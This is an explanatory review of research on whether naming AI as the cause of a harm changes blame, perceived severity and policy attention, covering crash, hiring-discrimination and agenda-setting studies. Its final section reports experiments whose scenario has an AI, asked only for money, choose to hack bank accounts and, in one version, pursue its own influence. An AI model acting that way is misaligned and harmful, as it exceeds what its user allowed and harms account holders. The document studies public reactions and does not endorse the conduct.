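# Does naming AI as the cause of a harm change public risk judgments and policy attention?

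## What does it mean to name AI as the cause, and how can the effect be measured?

Attribution to AI is a statement, true or false, that an artificial intelligence system caused or helped to cause an event. Crash investigators make such statements, as do journalists, lawyers, police forces and companies announcing layoffs. Psychologists, communication researchers and political scientists study whether people judge the same harm differently when they hear it attributed to AI rather than to another cause, and whether politicians then spend more time on the problem. Their work builds on older research into how people perceive risk and assign blame, and how problems reach the political agenda.

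The term "AI" is used loosely. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), which draws on interviews with 57 AI professionals and an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, points out that on social media alone "AI" can mean the algorithm that ranks a person's feed, an automated account posing as a human, or the topic under discussion. It also notes that entrepreneurs and journalists use the term to command attention. Saying that AI caused a harm can likewise mean that a system acted with nobody watching, that a fraudster used one to clone a voice, or that a firm cut staff to pay for one.

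In a hypothetical case, a hospital patient receives ten times the right dose of a blood thinner and spends four days in intensive care before recovering. In one version of the story, a pharmacist misread the prescription, and in the other, an AI system that processes prescriptions misread it. All other details are the same.

### What could change between the two tellings

The two tellings might lead readers to different judgments of how serious the event is (perceived severity), how far the pharmacist or the system brought the overdose about (causal responsibility), or how much moral criticism someone deserves for it (blame). Readers might want a new law after one telling but not the other. The issue might also rise or fall in salience, its rank among the things people worry about without prompting.

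These need not all change together. A reader could give the injury the same rating in both versions but want a law only in the AI version, because a tired pharmacist makes one mistake while the same software may be running in 300 hospitals. Another reader could think the software caused the overdose but blame only the hospital that bought it.

Psychologists have modelled how that second reader assigns blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with mock jurors, uses the Path Model of Blame, developed by Bertram Malle and colleagues. In this model, blame for unintended harm depends on whether the agent caused the outcome, had an obligation to prevent it, and could have done so. Software can plainly cause harm, but people disagree about whether it can have obligations. Legal fault is a separate question, because under current American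 tort law an AI system cannot be a defendant or pay anyone. Who should pay is also separate from who is responsible. The paper cites earlier work in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more.

Support for a law also depends on its design, which accident reports don't cover. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) showed people pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. One might aim at safety, come from government authorities and apply nationally, while the other might aim at innovation, come from technology firms and apply internationally. Respondents chose between the two and rated their support for each. The proposals described no particular harm, so the answers concern the design of the rule. Salience is different from support, because someone may readily agree that the government should regulate prescription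 software, yet never mention AI when asked to name the country's most important problems.

Still, people's judgments of cause and blame don't always differ. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to generate money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI at 80.4 for causality and 78.4 for blame, and the user at 42.2 and 45. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) asked about blame and causal responsibility separately, found no significant difference between the answers, and pooled them. It seems right to ask about the two separately and pool the answers only if the data justify it.

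### Four designs that are easy to confuse

In a same-event comparison, researchers write one vignette (a short description for participants to read and judge), vary only the stated cause, and randomly assign each participant to a version. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in politics, age, experience with computers and everything else. If the group that read about the prescription system then gives higher severity ratings, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, researchers can conclude that the stated cause produced it, which they can't do with the other common designs.

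The design is limited because readers fill in what a vignette leaves out. If they read that software misread the prescription, some will assume that the hospital had sacked its pharmacists to save money, and their anger will be partly about the sacking. Naming AI still affected their judgment, but partly through an assumption about something the vignette didn't mention. Researchers can prevent this by including the same detail about the pharmacists in both versions, although the story then reads less like news.

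The choice of alternative cause also affects what a study can show. If participants read that either an AI system or a pharmacist caused an overdose, researchers cannot separate a reaction to AI from a reaction to machines in general. Adding a third version, in which an ordinary database error caused the overdose, would help. Nguyen and colleagues note that whether people blame humans or machines more depends on the comparison, as in the driving experiments. Researchers can also learn little about salience from a vignette, because they have already drawn the participant's attention to the event.

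Other researchers give one group an article stressing the dangers of AI and another group an article stressing its benefits. The articles also differ in tone, examples, the experts they quote and the number of harms they mention. If readers of the alarming article want more regulation, the researchers can conclude that this message persuades people, but they can't tell whether the word "AI" contributed, because an equally alarming article about ordinary software or careless hospitals might have had the same effect. The design is still a good way to study persuasion, and campaigners may care about little else.

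In labelling experiments, researchers show everyone the same text and tell only some of them that AI wrote it. This isolates the effect of the label, but it differs from the same-event comparison because AI is named as the author of a text, not the cause of an injury. If readers trust a news item less when told that AI wrote it, that shows something about their attitude to AI writing. They might still judge an overdose by the same standard whether AI or a person made the error.

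Finally, some surveys and experiments examine which AI harms alarm people most. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked Americans how concerned they were about eight possible outcomes of AI. Almost 40 percent were "extremely concerned" that realistic fake photos and audio could manipulate an election, and another 18 percent were "very concerned". Fewer than 30 percent gave either answer about robots caring for the elderly. The ranking is useful for deciding which AI risk to explain first, but it can't show whether naming AI as the cause changes people's concern, because every item involves AI. People may be just as concerned about election manipulation when a person makes the fakes with editing software.

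### Why AI might make a harm seem worse

The main reason to expect an effect comes from the psychology of risk. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable and potentially catastrophic they were. The ratings clustered into two factors. Dread covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom they hurt. Unfamiliarity covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science, or slow to show their damage. Laypeople's risk judgments followed these factors, above all dread. The more they dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed expected yearly deaths much more closely.

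Slovic also argued that people read some accidents as signals. A train wreck may kill many people but cause little wider disturbance, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in a poorly understood system can have enormous consequences if people take it as a warning of worse to come. Slovic's standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which killed nobody at the time but set back the entire nuclear industry. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) expanded this idea into a framework for explaining why risks that experts consider minor often cause strong public concern. They argued that psychological, social, institutional and cultural processes can amplify or dampen the response to a hazard.

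If people see AI as new, opaque and hard to control, this scheme yields a prediction about how naming AI as the cause of a harm affects risk judgments. Slovic's evidence doesn't test that prediction, because it compares different hazards, and nuclear power differs from bicycles in many ways besides dread. AI also becomes more familiar as more people use it. Nguyen and colleagues report that almost half of American adults had used generative AI chatbots by June 2026, so a result from the years when few people had used one may no longer hold.

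In the overdose case, the patient's four days in intensive care are equally bad in both tellings, and a sensible participant may say so. The tellings differ in what the overdose signals about future harm. A study that asks only "how serious was this?" could therefore miss the effect, so researchers should also ask how likely the same thing is to happen again, and to how many people.

### From a reader's judgment to the political agenda

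Readers can react strongly to a harm without the issue ever reaching a legislature. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw studied one step along the way, the link between news coverage and what voters consider important. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, and compared the answers with the space and prominence that the news media had given each issue. The two rankings matched almost perfectly. McCombs and Shaw argued that readers learn how much importance to attach to an issue from the amount and position of its coverage. Agenda-setting is this process by which some problems gain attention and others do not. A correlation in one town can't establish whether coverage shaped voters' priorities or the reverse, since editors also respond to what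 their readers care about.

Framing affects how people understand an issue once they are paying attention to it, by making some aspects more prominent than others. A newspaper could run the overdose as a story about understaffed hospitals or about untested software, with every fact correct in both. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how their field moved towards framing as it expanded from the salience of issues to the salience of their particular attributes. Agenda-setting and framing are both relevant to AI coverage. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 online articles from six countries and classified the harms they reported. Among American outlets, right-leaning ones gave most prominence to malicious use of AI, and left-leaning ones to socioeconomic and environmental harm. These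 findings describe what outlets publish and don't show whether their readers come to have the same worries.

The standard account of how issues gain government attention is John Kingdon's, from his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises it as three largely independent streams: problems competing for attention, policy ideas developed by people inside and outside government, and political conditions. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, and policy entrepreneurs try to join the three. These are people who invest time and money in a favoured solution, which they may have been promoting for years. On this account, the stated cause of the overdose could matter a good deal without making anyone more upset, because it affects which existing solution fits. Blaming the pharmacist's error helps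 people promoting a staffing bill, for example, while blaming the software's error helps people promoting a certification scheme. DeLeo and colleagues also report the complaint that scholars applying the theory often fail to define or measure its concepts consistently, which makes it easy to find a "window" after the fact.

A window sometimes opens because of a focusing event. Thomas Birkland used this term in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He meant sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or hint at greater future harm, and that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. The hint of future harm is close to Slovic's signal. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* cautions that not every such event works as a focusing event, and that policy change also requires policymakers to attend to the problem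 and learn from it. A single overdose would probably be too small to be a focusing event, whatever its cause. Studies of the US policy agenda can test whether larger events attributed to AI work as focusing events.

### Reading the numbers

Suppose 400 people read the overdose story, half of them in each version, and rate its severity from one to ten. The AI version averages 6.4 and the pharmacist version 5.9. Whether half a point is a lot depends on how widely individual ratings scatter. If their standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of one rating from the average, is 2 points in each group, then the effect size is

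d = (6.4 − 5.9) / 2 = 0.25.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that about 60 percent of the people who read the AI version score above the pharmacist group's average, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. If people agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 1 in the ratings, the same half-point difference would be a d of 0.5. With 200 people per group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the d of 0.25 (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 0.05 to 0.45.

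Effect sizes calculated in different ways are not interchangeable. In the bank-hacking experiment, each person rated both the AI and the user, and the researchers divided the average gap between the two ratings, 38 points for causality, by the standard deviation of the individual gaps. The result was 0.78 (interval 0.4 to 1.1). Dividing by the standard deviation of the ratings themselves, about 29 points, would give roughly 1.3. Neither number is comparable to the 0.25 from the overdose story, because the bank-hacking experiment compared two agents within one event and never changed the event's stated cause.

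A null result, meaning no detected effect, needs the same attention to uncertainty. For *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), researchers asked 34 fire-service staff who would be most responsible if a self-driving ambulance crashed, once for ordinary driving and once for an emergency run. Thirty named the same party both times. With so few people, the data are compatible with anything from about 3 to 27 percent of such staff changing their answer, so they don't establish that the emergency makes little difference.

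Splitting a sample that small between two versions of a story makes the estimate even less precise. With 17 people reading each version of the overdose, identical averages would still leave an interval from about −0.7 to 0.7, wide enough to include a substantial effect in either direction. If the true effect were a medium 0.5, the study would detect it only about three times in ten. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, researchers need nearly 400 people per version. With 800 per version, identical averages would leave an interval of about 0.1 on either side of zero, narrow enough to conclude that the versions differ little, if at all.

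## Is the same harm judged worse when a machine caused it?

Researchers who compare reactions to the same harm from a person and from a machine have mostly used car crashes, because either could plausibly cause the same crash. In a typical experiment from 2022, Peng Liu and Yong Du showed 325 Chinese participants a mock news report about a fatal crash involving a semi-automated car, in which a person and a computer shared the driving. Some participants read that the human driver had caused the crash, and the rest read that the automated system had. Chu, Liu and colleagues later reanalysed the data in *Road Rage Against the Machine* (2026). On scales from one to ten, blame averaged 7.92 for the automated system and 7.42 for the human driver (d = 0.27). The gap was wider for causal responsibility (d = 0.36) and widest for the negative feelings that the crash aroused (d = 0.42). With about 160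 people per version, the true effect on blame could be from about 0.05 to 0.5.

The blame result is also hard to interpret because Liu and Du worded most of the questions differently for the two groups. People who read about the human driver rated "the driver", while those who read about the machine rated "the automated driving system and its manufacturer", and the Chinese word for manufacturer implies a company. Some of the extra blame may be what people would put on any company whose product killed someone. Only the question about feelings was the same in both versions.

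In November 2023, Chu and colleagues tested a new scenario with 259 Chinese participants. A supermarket chain's vehicle, with or without a human driver, swerves to avoid a car that has suddenly changed lanes, loses control and kills a pedestrian on the pavement. Participants blamed the machine more than the human driver (6.73 against 5.24, d = 0.59) and held it somewhat more causally responsible (d = 0.30). They reported almost identical negative feelings in the two cases (7.38 and 7.43). This was the only measure without the earlier wording problem, because the questions about blame and causal responsibility again included the manufacturer.

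### Judges, taxis and tsunamis

Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, avoided the wording problem by making a taxi company the defendant in both the human-driven and self-driving versions. They gave a short questionnaire to 967 trial judges, nearly all from the United States, at judicial education conferences. In the first experiment, a taxi hits a jaywalking pedestrian who has glanced at her phone. Light reflected off a mirrored building has interfered with either the driver's vision or the car's sensors. The judges read that self-driving and human-driven cars have similar accident rates, then divided the fault between the pedestrian and the company.

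On average, the judges assigned the company 52 percent of the fault when the taxi drove itself and 43 percent when a person drove it (d just under 0.4). In the states where these judges sat, a plaintiff who bears more than half the fault recovers nothing. Under that rule, 67 percent of the judges in the self-driving version would have let the pedestrian recover something, compared with 51 percent in the human-driver version.

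The size of the gap varied with the human driver's name. In Minnesota and Texas, judges assigned the company an average of 39 percent of the fault when the driver was Brad, 43 percent when it was DeShawn and 47 percent when it was Bonnie, compared with 52 percent when the taxi drove itself. Rachlinski and Wistrich found no statistically significant difference between the results for Bonnie and the self-driving taxi, so a study that used only her name might have reported no bias against self-driving cars.

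Of all this work, their second experiment comes closest to measuring perceived severity in something other than rating points. The company had accepted full liability, and the judges only had to set damages for the pedestrian's pain and suffering. Two years after the accident, he had a stiff neck, severe headaches and some numbness in one hand. The average award was $330,000 when the taxi drove itself and $256,000 when a person drove it. The median was $100,000 in both versions, so the typical award didn't change and the difference came from the extremes. Thirteen percent of judges awarded nothing in the human-driven version, compared with 6 percent in the self-driving one, and somewhat more judges awarded a million dollars or more against the self-driving taxi. The effect was still significant in an analysis that allowed for the lopsided distribution.

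The result has three limitations. More than a fifth of the judges gave no figure. The effect was also concentrated among the 86 judges who identified as Republicans. They awarded an average of $365,000 against the self-driving taxi and $172,000 against the human-driven one, while Democrats awarded similar amounts in both cases. Finally, Rachlinski and Wistrich acknowledge that some judges may have pictured a faster collision in the self-driving version, because human drivers often brake at the last moment. If so, those judges filled in a detail that the vignette left out and that bears directly on the injury.

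Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, ran a far larger set of comparisons, with dozens of scenarios and about 5,900 American participants, 150 to 200 of whom read each version of a scenario. In four of the scenarios, a supermarket chain's vehicle injures a pedestrian or a dog, either because the victim runs in front of it or because it swerves to avoid a falling tree. Participants rated the accident as slightly more harmful when the car had no driver, although the injuries were identical. The difference was clearest when the car swerved to avoid the tree and hit a pedestrian. Participants also rated the human driver's action as more morally right and more often said they would have done the same. They were asked whether the driver's *actions* were harmful, so a higher rating may partly express disapproval of the driver rather than a belief that the victim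 was worse off.

The pattern also appears in the book's scenarios about natural disasters. In one, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can either save half of them for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of failing. When the full evacuation failed and many people died, participants rated the algorithm's decision as more harmful and less moral than the politician's identical decision. When the decision-maker chose to save half the town and the other half died, participants rated the two about equally. Versions with a forest fire and a hurricane gave similar results.

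*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) varied both the difficulty of the driving situation and whether the driver was a person or a self-driving car. In two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, people rated blame for a series of crashes caused by a driver's mistake. They blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers overall, with effect sizes of roughly 0.35 and 0.25, though in the second study the difference was statistically clear for only two of the five crashes. Difficulty affected blame far more than whether the driver was human. Mistakes in simple situations received an average of about 73 points of blame out of 100, compared with about 47 in complex ones (d of around 1.6).

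The experiments above all compare a machine with a person, whereas *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) compares two machines. Participants read brief reports of accidents in factories, hospitals and other settings. The reports were identical except for whether an "autonomous robot" or a "machine" had injured someone. On a seven-point scale, the robot label raised blame by 0.29 points in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second, with about 145 people in each. So suggesting that a machine is autonomous increases blame, but only slightly. Participants did not rate how serious the injury was, so these experiments don't show whether the label also affects perceived severity.

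### Where people judge the human more harshly

Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked almost 5,000 people about fatal crashes in cars with two drivers, one in charge and the other supposed to watch and intervene. When the second driver wrongly took control and caused the crash, respondents blamed that driver, whether human or machine, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. But when a pedestrian died because neither driver braked, respondents blamed the human more than the machine, whichever had been in charge.

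This looks like the reverse of the other driving results, but the task was different. The trial judges weighed a taxi company against a pedestrian, and no judge saw both kinds of driver. Awad's respondents judged a person and a machine that were both at fault in the same car, and could treat the person as the one who should have known better. Liu and Du's car also had shared control, but only one of the two drivers caused the crash. The two findings therefore don't show that people have no consistent view. People seem to be harder on the machine than on the person when only one of them fails, and harder on the person when both fail together.

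Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, also put humans and machines in the same story but had each act independently. Across three studies with 628 participants in total, the stories covered driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, and the size of that effect did not depend on whether the agent was human or machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. The finding is plausible and fits with Franklin and colleagues' evidence that the nature of the mistake matters most. But it is weak evidence that being human or machine makes no difference, because with around 210 people per study, an effect as small as Liu and Du's 0.27 could easily go undetected unless each participant judged many stories.

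Research on discrimination contradicts this most directly. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues describe a fictional software company that hires almost no women because either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm rates them lower than men in the first round of screening. Among 770 Americans, average outrage was 73.4 out of 100 when a person was responsible and 61.1 when the algorithm was (d = 0.42). This effect is as large as any in Liu and Du's crash study, but in the opposite direction.

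The researchers first tested 240 people, found no significant difference, and then registered a plan to enlarge the sample to about 800. Adding participants after an unclear result makes a false positive more likely, but five further experiments, covering discrimination by race, age and gender, found effects in the same direction. The estimates ranged from 0.80 in the smallest experiment, with 122 people, to 0.26 in the largest, with 1,503 people in Britain. The largest experiment gives the most reliable estimate, so the true effect is probably nearer the low end. Bigman and colleagues also tested 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms to see whether the leniency came from ignorance about algorithms. These employees were also less outraged by the algorithm, and the gap was widest among those who considered themselves most knowledgeable about AI.

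Hidalgo and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in scenarios about hiring, university admissions, pay rises and policing. Participants held the human more responsible than the machine for a biased outcome. In several cases, such as an admissions process biased against African American or Hispanic applicants, they also rated the human's actions as more harmful and less moral. People also judged humans more harshly in a few other situations that involved no injury. They thought it worse for a human cleaner than for a robot to wipe a bathroom floor with an old national flag, and slightly worse for a human songwriter than for a machine to plagiarise lyrics.

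Whether harm seems worse when a machine causes it depends on the kind of harm. People tend to judge machines more harshly than humans for physical accidents, but less harshly for unfairness and disrespect. Any good explanation has to account for both patterns.

### Testing the explanations

Liu and Du explained their finding by the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge a risk by how it makes one feel. On this view, people feel worse about a crash when a machine caused it, and so they blame the machine more. In 2014, Michael Siegrist and Bernadette Sütterlin had reported a comparable pattern for natural hazards. People rated the same loss, such as the same number of dead birds, as worse when humans had caused it than when nature had, and their feelings about the event accounted for the difference. Rachlinski and Wistrich see a strong resemblance between research on artificial and natural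 harms and the damages that judges awarded in their own study.

People judge a loss as worse when humans rather than nature caused it, but they judge a crash as less bad when a human rather than a machine was driving. A general reaction to artificial things could explain both results, since oil spills and self-driving cars are both products of industry, but it would not explain why an algorithm that screens job applicants provokes less outrage than a person does. Negative feeling probably contributes to some of these judgments, but people can evidently blame machines more without it. In a new crash scenario written by Chu and colleagues, participants blamed the machine considerably more than the human driver without feeling any worse. GPT-4, the OpenAI language model that was the paper's main subject, also blamed the machine more in that scenario, and the researchers doubt that it felt anything.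 They caution, however, that a language model may arrive at the same answer by a different route, so its answers are weak evidence about people.

Perhaps people expect more of machines and so are less forgiving when they fail. This would explain the judges' verdicts, and *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, a study of six crash scenarios, offers some support. In five scenarios, participants blamed the self-driving car more than a human driver. In the sixth they blamed the human far more, and a follow-up experiment traced the reversal to their belief that a human could have foreseen the danger more easily. Apparently people judge each driver by what they think that kind of driver can do, rather than always holding machines to a higher standard. This could also explain Awad's results, if people think a human watching the road ought to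 notice when the computer has missed a pedestrian.

Franklin and colleagues found evidence against the simplest version of this idea, that people blame machines because they think machines drive better. Participants said they had expected a mistake more strongly from self-driving cars than from human drivers (d = 0.24). However, they were asked after five stories about crashes, which could have changed their expectations. Franklin and colleagues also point out that expecting something is different from demanding it. Someone can believe that self-driving cars are worse drivers than humans and still insist that they be better before they are allowed on the road.

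High expectations don't explain the discrimination results well. In another of Bigman's experiments, participants rated the algorithm about twice as objective as the human specialist (51 points against 25), even after reading that it had marked women down. If disappointment made people angry, they should have been angrier with the algorithm than with the specialist. Instead, they seem to have excused the algorithm because it appeared objective.

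Motive does explain those results. Bigman and colleagues asked participants how much prejudice had driven the decision, and the average answer was 75 out of 100 for the person and 59 for the algorithm. After the researchers controlled for this difference, no difference in outrage remained. That analysis alone can't prove that perceived prejudice causes outrage, because the researchers only measured perceived prejudice. In a later experiment they varied it by describing the algorithm as the work of male programmers at a company known for sexism, and outrage went up.

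Even so, people don't always see algorithms as less prejudiced. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four studies with 1,252 participants, who attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a person for the same discriminatory act. Bigman worked on both projects, so the conflict isn't between competing research groups. The abstract doesn't report whether participants were also more outraged. If motive matters as much as Bigman and colleagues argue, they should have been, and the milder reaction to algorithms would then depend on whether people have come to think of them as biased.

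Hidalgo and colleagues tried to cover accidents and discrimination with a single principle, that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They fitted statistical models to the ratings from all their scenarios. Leaving out the constants, the pattern that Hidalgo describes in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* is roughly this:

wrongness of a machine's action ≈ b × harm

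wrongness of a human's action ≈ c × harm × intention

To illustrate the formulas with invented values, suppose that people rate the harm of an event at 0.8 on a scale from zero to one, that b is 0.5 and that c is 1. A machine's action then scores 0.4 regardless of its perceived intention. A human's action scores 0.08 if it seems plainly accidental, with an intention rating of 0.1, and 0.72 if it seems plainly deliberate, with a rating of 0.9. Under these formulas, people therefore judge machines more harshly in accidents and humans more harshly when the harm looks deliberate. Hidalgo and colleagues add that people tend to see human actions as either fully intended or not intended at all, and machine actions as somewhere in between, which widens the difference in both kinds of case.

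The formula is an elegant summary, but it has at least three weaknesses. The first is that its measure of harm already depends on who or what caused the injury. Participants rated the same injury as more harmful when a machine caused it, and the formula doesn't explain why. The book itself says that differences in perceived intention mostly explain why people judge humans more harshly in cases of unfairness, but not why they judge machines more harshly in cases of physical harm.

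The formula also doesn't fully explain the tsunami scenario. Participants thought the politician and the algorithm had acted equally intentionally in attempting the evacuation that failed, which should have given the politician no advantage, yet they judged the politician more kindly. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people give a human credit for trying to do the right thing and see the machine as merely defective. This is a reasonable idea, but it concerns motive, and the ratings measured whether the agent acted on purpose, not whether it meant well. Bigman and colleagues measured motive and intention separately and found that both helped explain outrage, but motive mattered more.

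For *Humans, machines, and double standards (2023)*, psychologists in Düsseldorf asked 360 people to judge crashes in which the driver had to kill either the person in the car or one, two or five pedestrians. If people judged machines mainly by outcomes, the number of lives saved should have mattered more for self-driving cars than for human drivers. The first experiment found a small sign of this, but a second did not confirm it. Participants approved more of saving more lives whether a human or a machine was driving, and they thought either choice more justifiable when a human made it. A well-known experiment by Bertram Malle and others had found that people blamed a human for diverting a runaway train to save four miners at the cost of one, and a robot for failing to divert it. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated that experiment with 200 participants, they found only a slight, non-significant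 tendency in the same direction, which agrees with the Düsseldorf results.

Some researchers think the difference depends on how much of a mind people see in the machine. The second Düsseldorf experiment gave the self-driving car a name, Alina, and described it as having thoughts. The gap between judgments of the car and of the human driver shrank but didn't close. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, also varied how human-like a machine seemed, and Chu and colleagues cite their results as evidence that perceived agency, the capacity to plan and act, plays a role. But Dawtry and Callan found that people who saw more agency in a robot blamed it more than an ordinary machine. These findings could both be true. People may start to blame a machine when they see a little agency in it, but judge it with some of the understanding they extend to each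 other when they see much more. Nobody has yet tested the whole range of perceived agency in one experiment.

The evidence so far fits two separate processes better than a single principle. When an act is wrong largely because of the attitude behind it, as with sexism or disrespect for a flag, people judge an agent less harshly if they think it has no attitudes. Motive matters less when the wrong is a physical injury, and people then judge a machine more harshly because of what they think it should be able to do, and perhaps also because machines in general make them uneasy. If this is right, naming AI as the cause should reduce anger at an insulting or unfair decision but increase blame for a death, so looking for one overall effect would be pointless.

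### When harsher judgment is reasonable

Chu and colleagues call the harsher judgment of machines a bias but leave open whether it is a mistake. It could reflect sensible doubts about an unfamiliar technology or put useful pressure on companies to improve it. Whether the harsher judgment is justified depends on what people are judging.

The damages experiment is the clearest case of an error. Compensation for pain and suffering is supposed to depend on the pain, and a stiff neck hurts as much whether a person or a machine was driving. The judges had no good reason to award more when a machine was driving, unless they inferred a more violent collision. Rachlinski and Wistrich suspect that some judges used compensatory damages to punish the company, as mock jurors sometimes do.

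The division of fault is less clear. A human driver can cause a serious accident through the kind of brief inattention almost everyone has experienced. When a self-driving car fails, Rachlinski and Wistrich note, the cause may be a decision that engineers made months earlier, with time to think and a duty to test. That could justify blaming the company more. But the judges knew only that glare had fooled the sensors, as it had fooled the driver's eyes in the other version, and had no evidence that anyone had tested the car badly.

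The strongest reason to take a machine's accident more seriously is that the same fault may cause more accidents. If glare dazzles one taxi driver, other drivers learn little about their own risk. If it causes a taxi's software to make a mistake, every car with the same software and sensors may make that mistake in similar glare. Suppose a human-driven fleet and a self-driving fleet each have 100 crashes a year. The human drivers' crashes might have nearly 100 different causes, while 40 of the self-driving cars' crashes might come from a single fault. Repairing that fault after the first crash could prevent the other 39. The first victim's injury is no worse than if a human driver had caused it, but it makes sense to investigate the crash more urgently, and perhaps to take the cars off the road until the fault is fixed.

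Most of the experiments don't measure concern about recurrence, so they can't distinguish it from simple prejudice against machines. A participant who rates a crash as more harmful when a machine caused it may be thinking that other cars in the fleet could have the same fault. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the fault was unique to one car. If those participants rated the crash no worse than one caused by a human driver, concern about recurrence would be the likely reason for the higher ratings.

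Judging machines too harshly can also do harm. Rachlinski and Wistrich worry that courts will impose so much liability on self-driving cars that people will keep using more dangerous ones. They note that Germany doubled the maximum liability for deaths and injuries when it legalised automated driving. Hidalgo and colleagues make the same point about a diagnostic tool that makes fewer mistakes than doctors. Awad's colleague Iyad Rahwan has the opposite worry about cars in which a human and a machine share control. If the public blames the human whenever both fail, manufacturers may escape pressure to fix their systems, and regulators may have to make up for it. Both concerns can be valid, since one is about self-driving cars and the other is about cars with shared control.

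The argument from repetition applies at least as strongly to discrimination, yet people judge discrimination more leniently when an algorithm is responsible. Bigman and colleagues observe that one biased recruiter might turn away hundreds of applicants, while a widely used algorithm could turn away thousands. They had considered that this might make people angrier at the algorithm, but found that people were less angry. Because outrage helps mobilise people against unfair treatment, the researchers fear that algorithmic discrimination will meet less resistance.

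That fear may be exaggerated, because people who are less angry at an algorithm can still be angry at the company that uses it. In one of their experiments, 458 people rated their outrage at the company before and after learning of the discrimination. Beforehand, their outrage was 24 points out of 100 if the company screened applicants with an algorithm and 11 if it used a human specialist. News of the discrimination raised outrage less in the algorithm version, but it ended up at about the same level, 65 against 60, which was not a significant difference. In another experiment, participants who compared two discriminating companies side by side were slightly less negative about the one with the algorithm, at 54 points against 60. So people seem to be lenient mostly towards the software, and only a little towards those who chose to use it.

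## Who is blamed once AI is named?

When an AI system harms someone, people can usually also blame whoever instructed it, the company that built it, any other company that deployed it, and sometimes a victim who could have been more careful. Participants in the crash experiments mostly judged one driver at a time, so the results can't show whether blaming the machine adds to the blame on these others or replaces some of it. The difference matters in practice because an AI system can't pay compensation or decide to supervise itself better.

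### Who chose to hack the bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, reports five studies that vary one story. The user, Henry Brown, asks only for money, and the AI chooses the crime itself. In Study 1, the bank-hacking experiment, participants blamed the AI more than Henry and thought it better able to foresee the losses (67.9 against 38.1 out of 100).

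In Study 2, Carro and Lagnado varied how much Henry decided, with just over 50 people reading each version. When Henry explicitly ordered the AI to break into the accounts, participants blamed him more than the AI (86.7 versus 47.4), the reverse of Study 1. When he asked only for money, the scores were close to those in Study 1. In the third version, he asked for nothing but told the AI that he hoped to fund a political campaign. The AI concluded that money would increase its own influence and hacked the bank. Participants gave the AI 73.2 for blame and Henry 49.4, almost the same as when he asked for money.

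Surprisingly, participants blamed an AI that starts seeking power as much as one that takes a vague request too far, although the first is much more alarming. Henry's score also stayed near 50, though he had done little more than talk about his ambitions. Some participants may have chosen the middle of the scale because they weren't sure what to think of him. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a ten-point difference between the two versions.

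In Study 3, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. The table combines average blame from Studies 2 and 3.

| Instruction | Party | Blame for giving the instruction | Blame for doing the hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the bank | Human | 87 | 87 |
| Hack the bank | AI | 57 | 47 |
| Make money | Human | 50 | 94 |
| Make money | AI | 26 | 74 |

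In every role, the human got 20 to 40 more points of blame than the AI did in the same role. This fits the earlier finding that people judge humans more harshly than machines for deliberate wrongs. In the swapped story, though, the AI wants the money for its own political campaign, and participants who found this hard to believe may have blamed it less for that reason.

Study 4 added the developer as a third target of blame. In the version where the AI chose to hack the bank, the developer had failed to test the AI's security properly. Participants blamed the developer most (82.2), followed by the AI (68.5) and Henry (36.4). In the version where Henry ordered the hacking, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. Here participants blamed Henry most (87.5), followed by the developer (77.8) and the AI (49.2).

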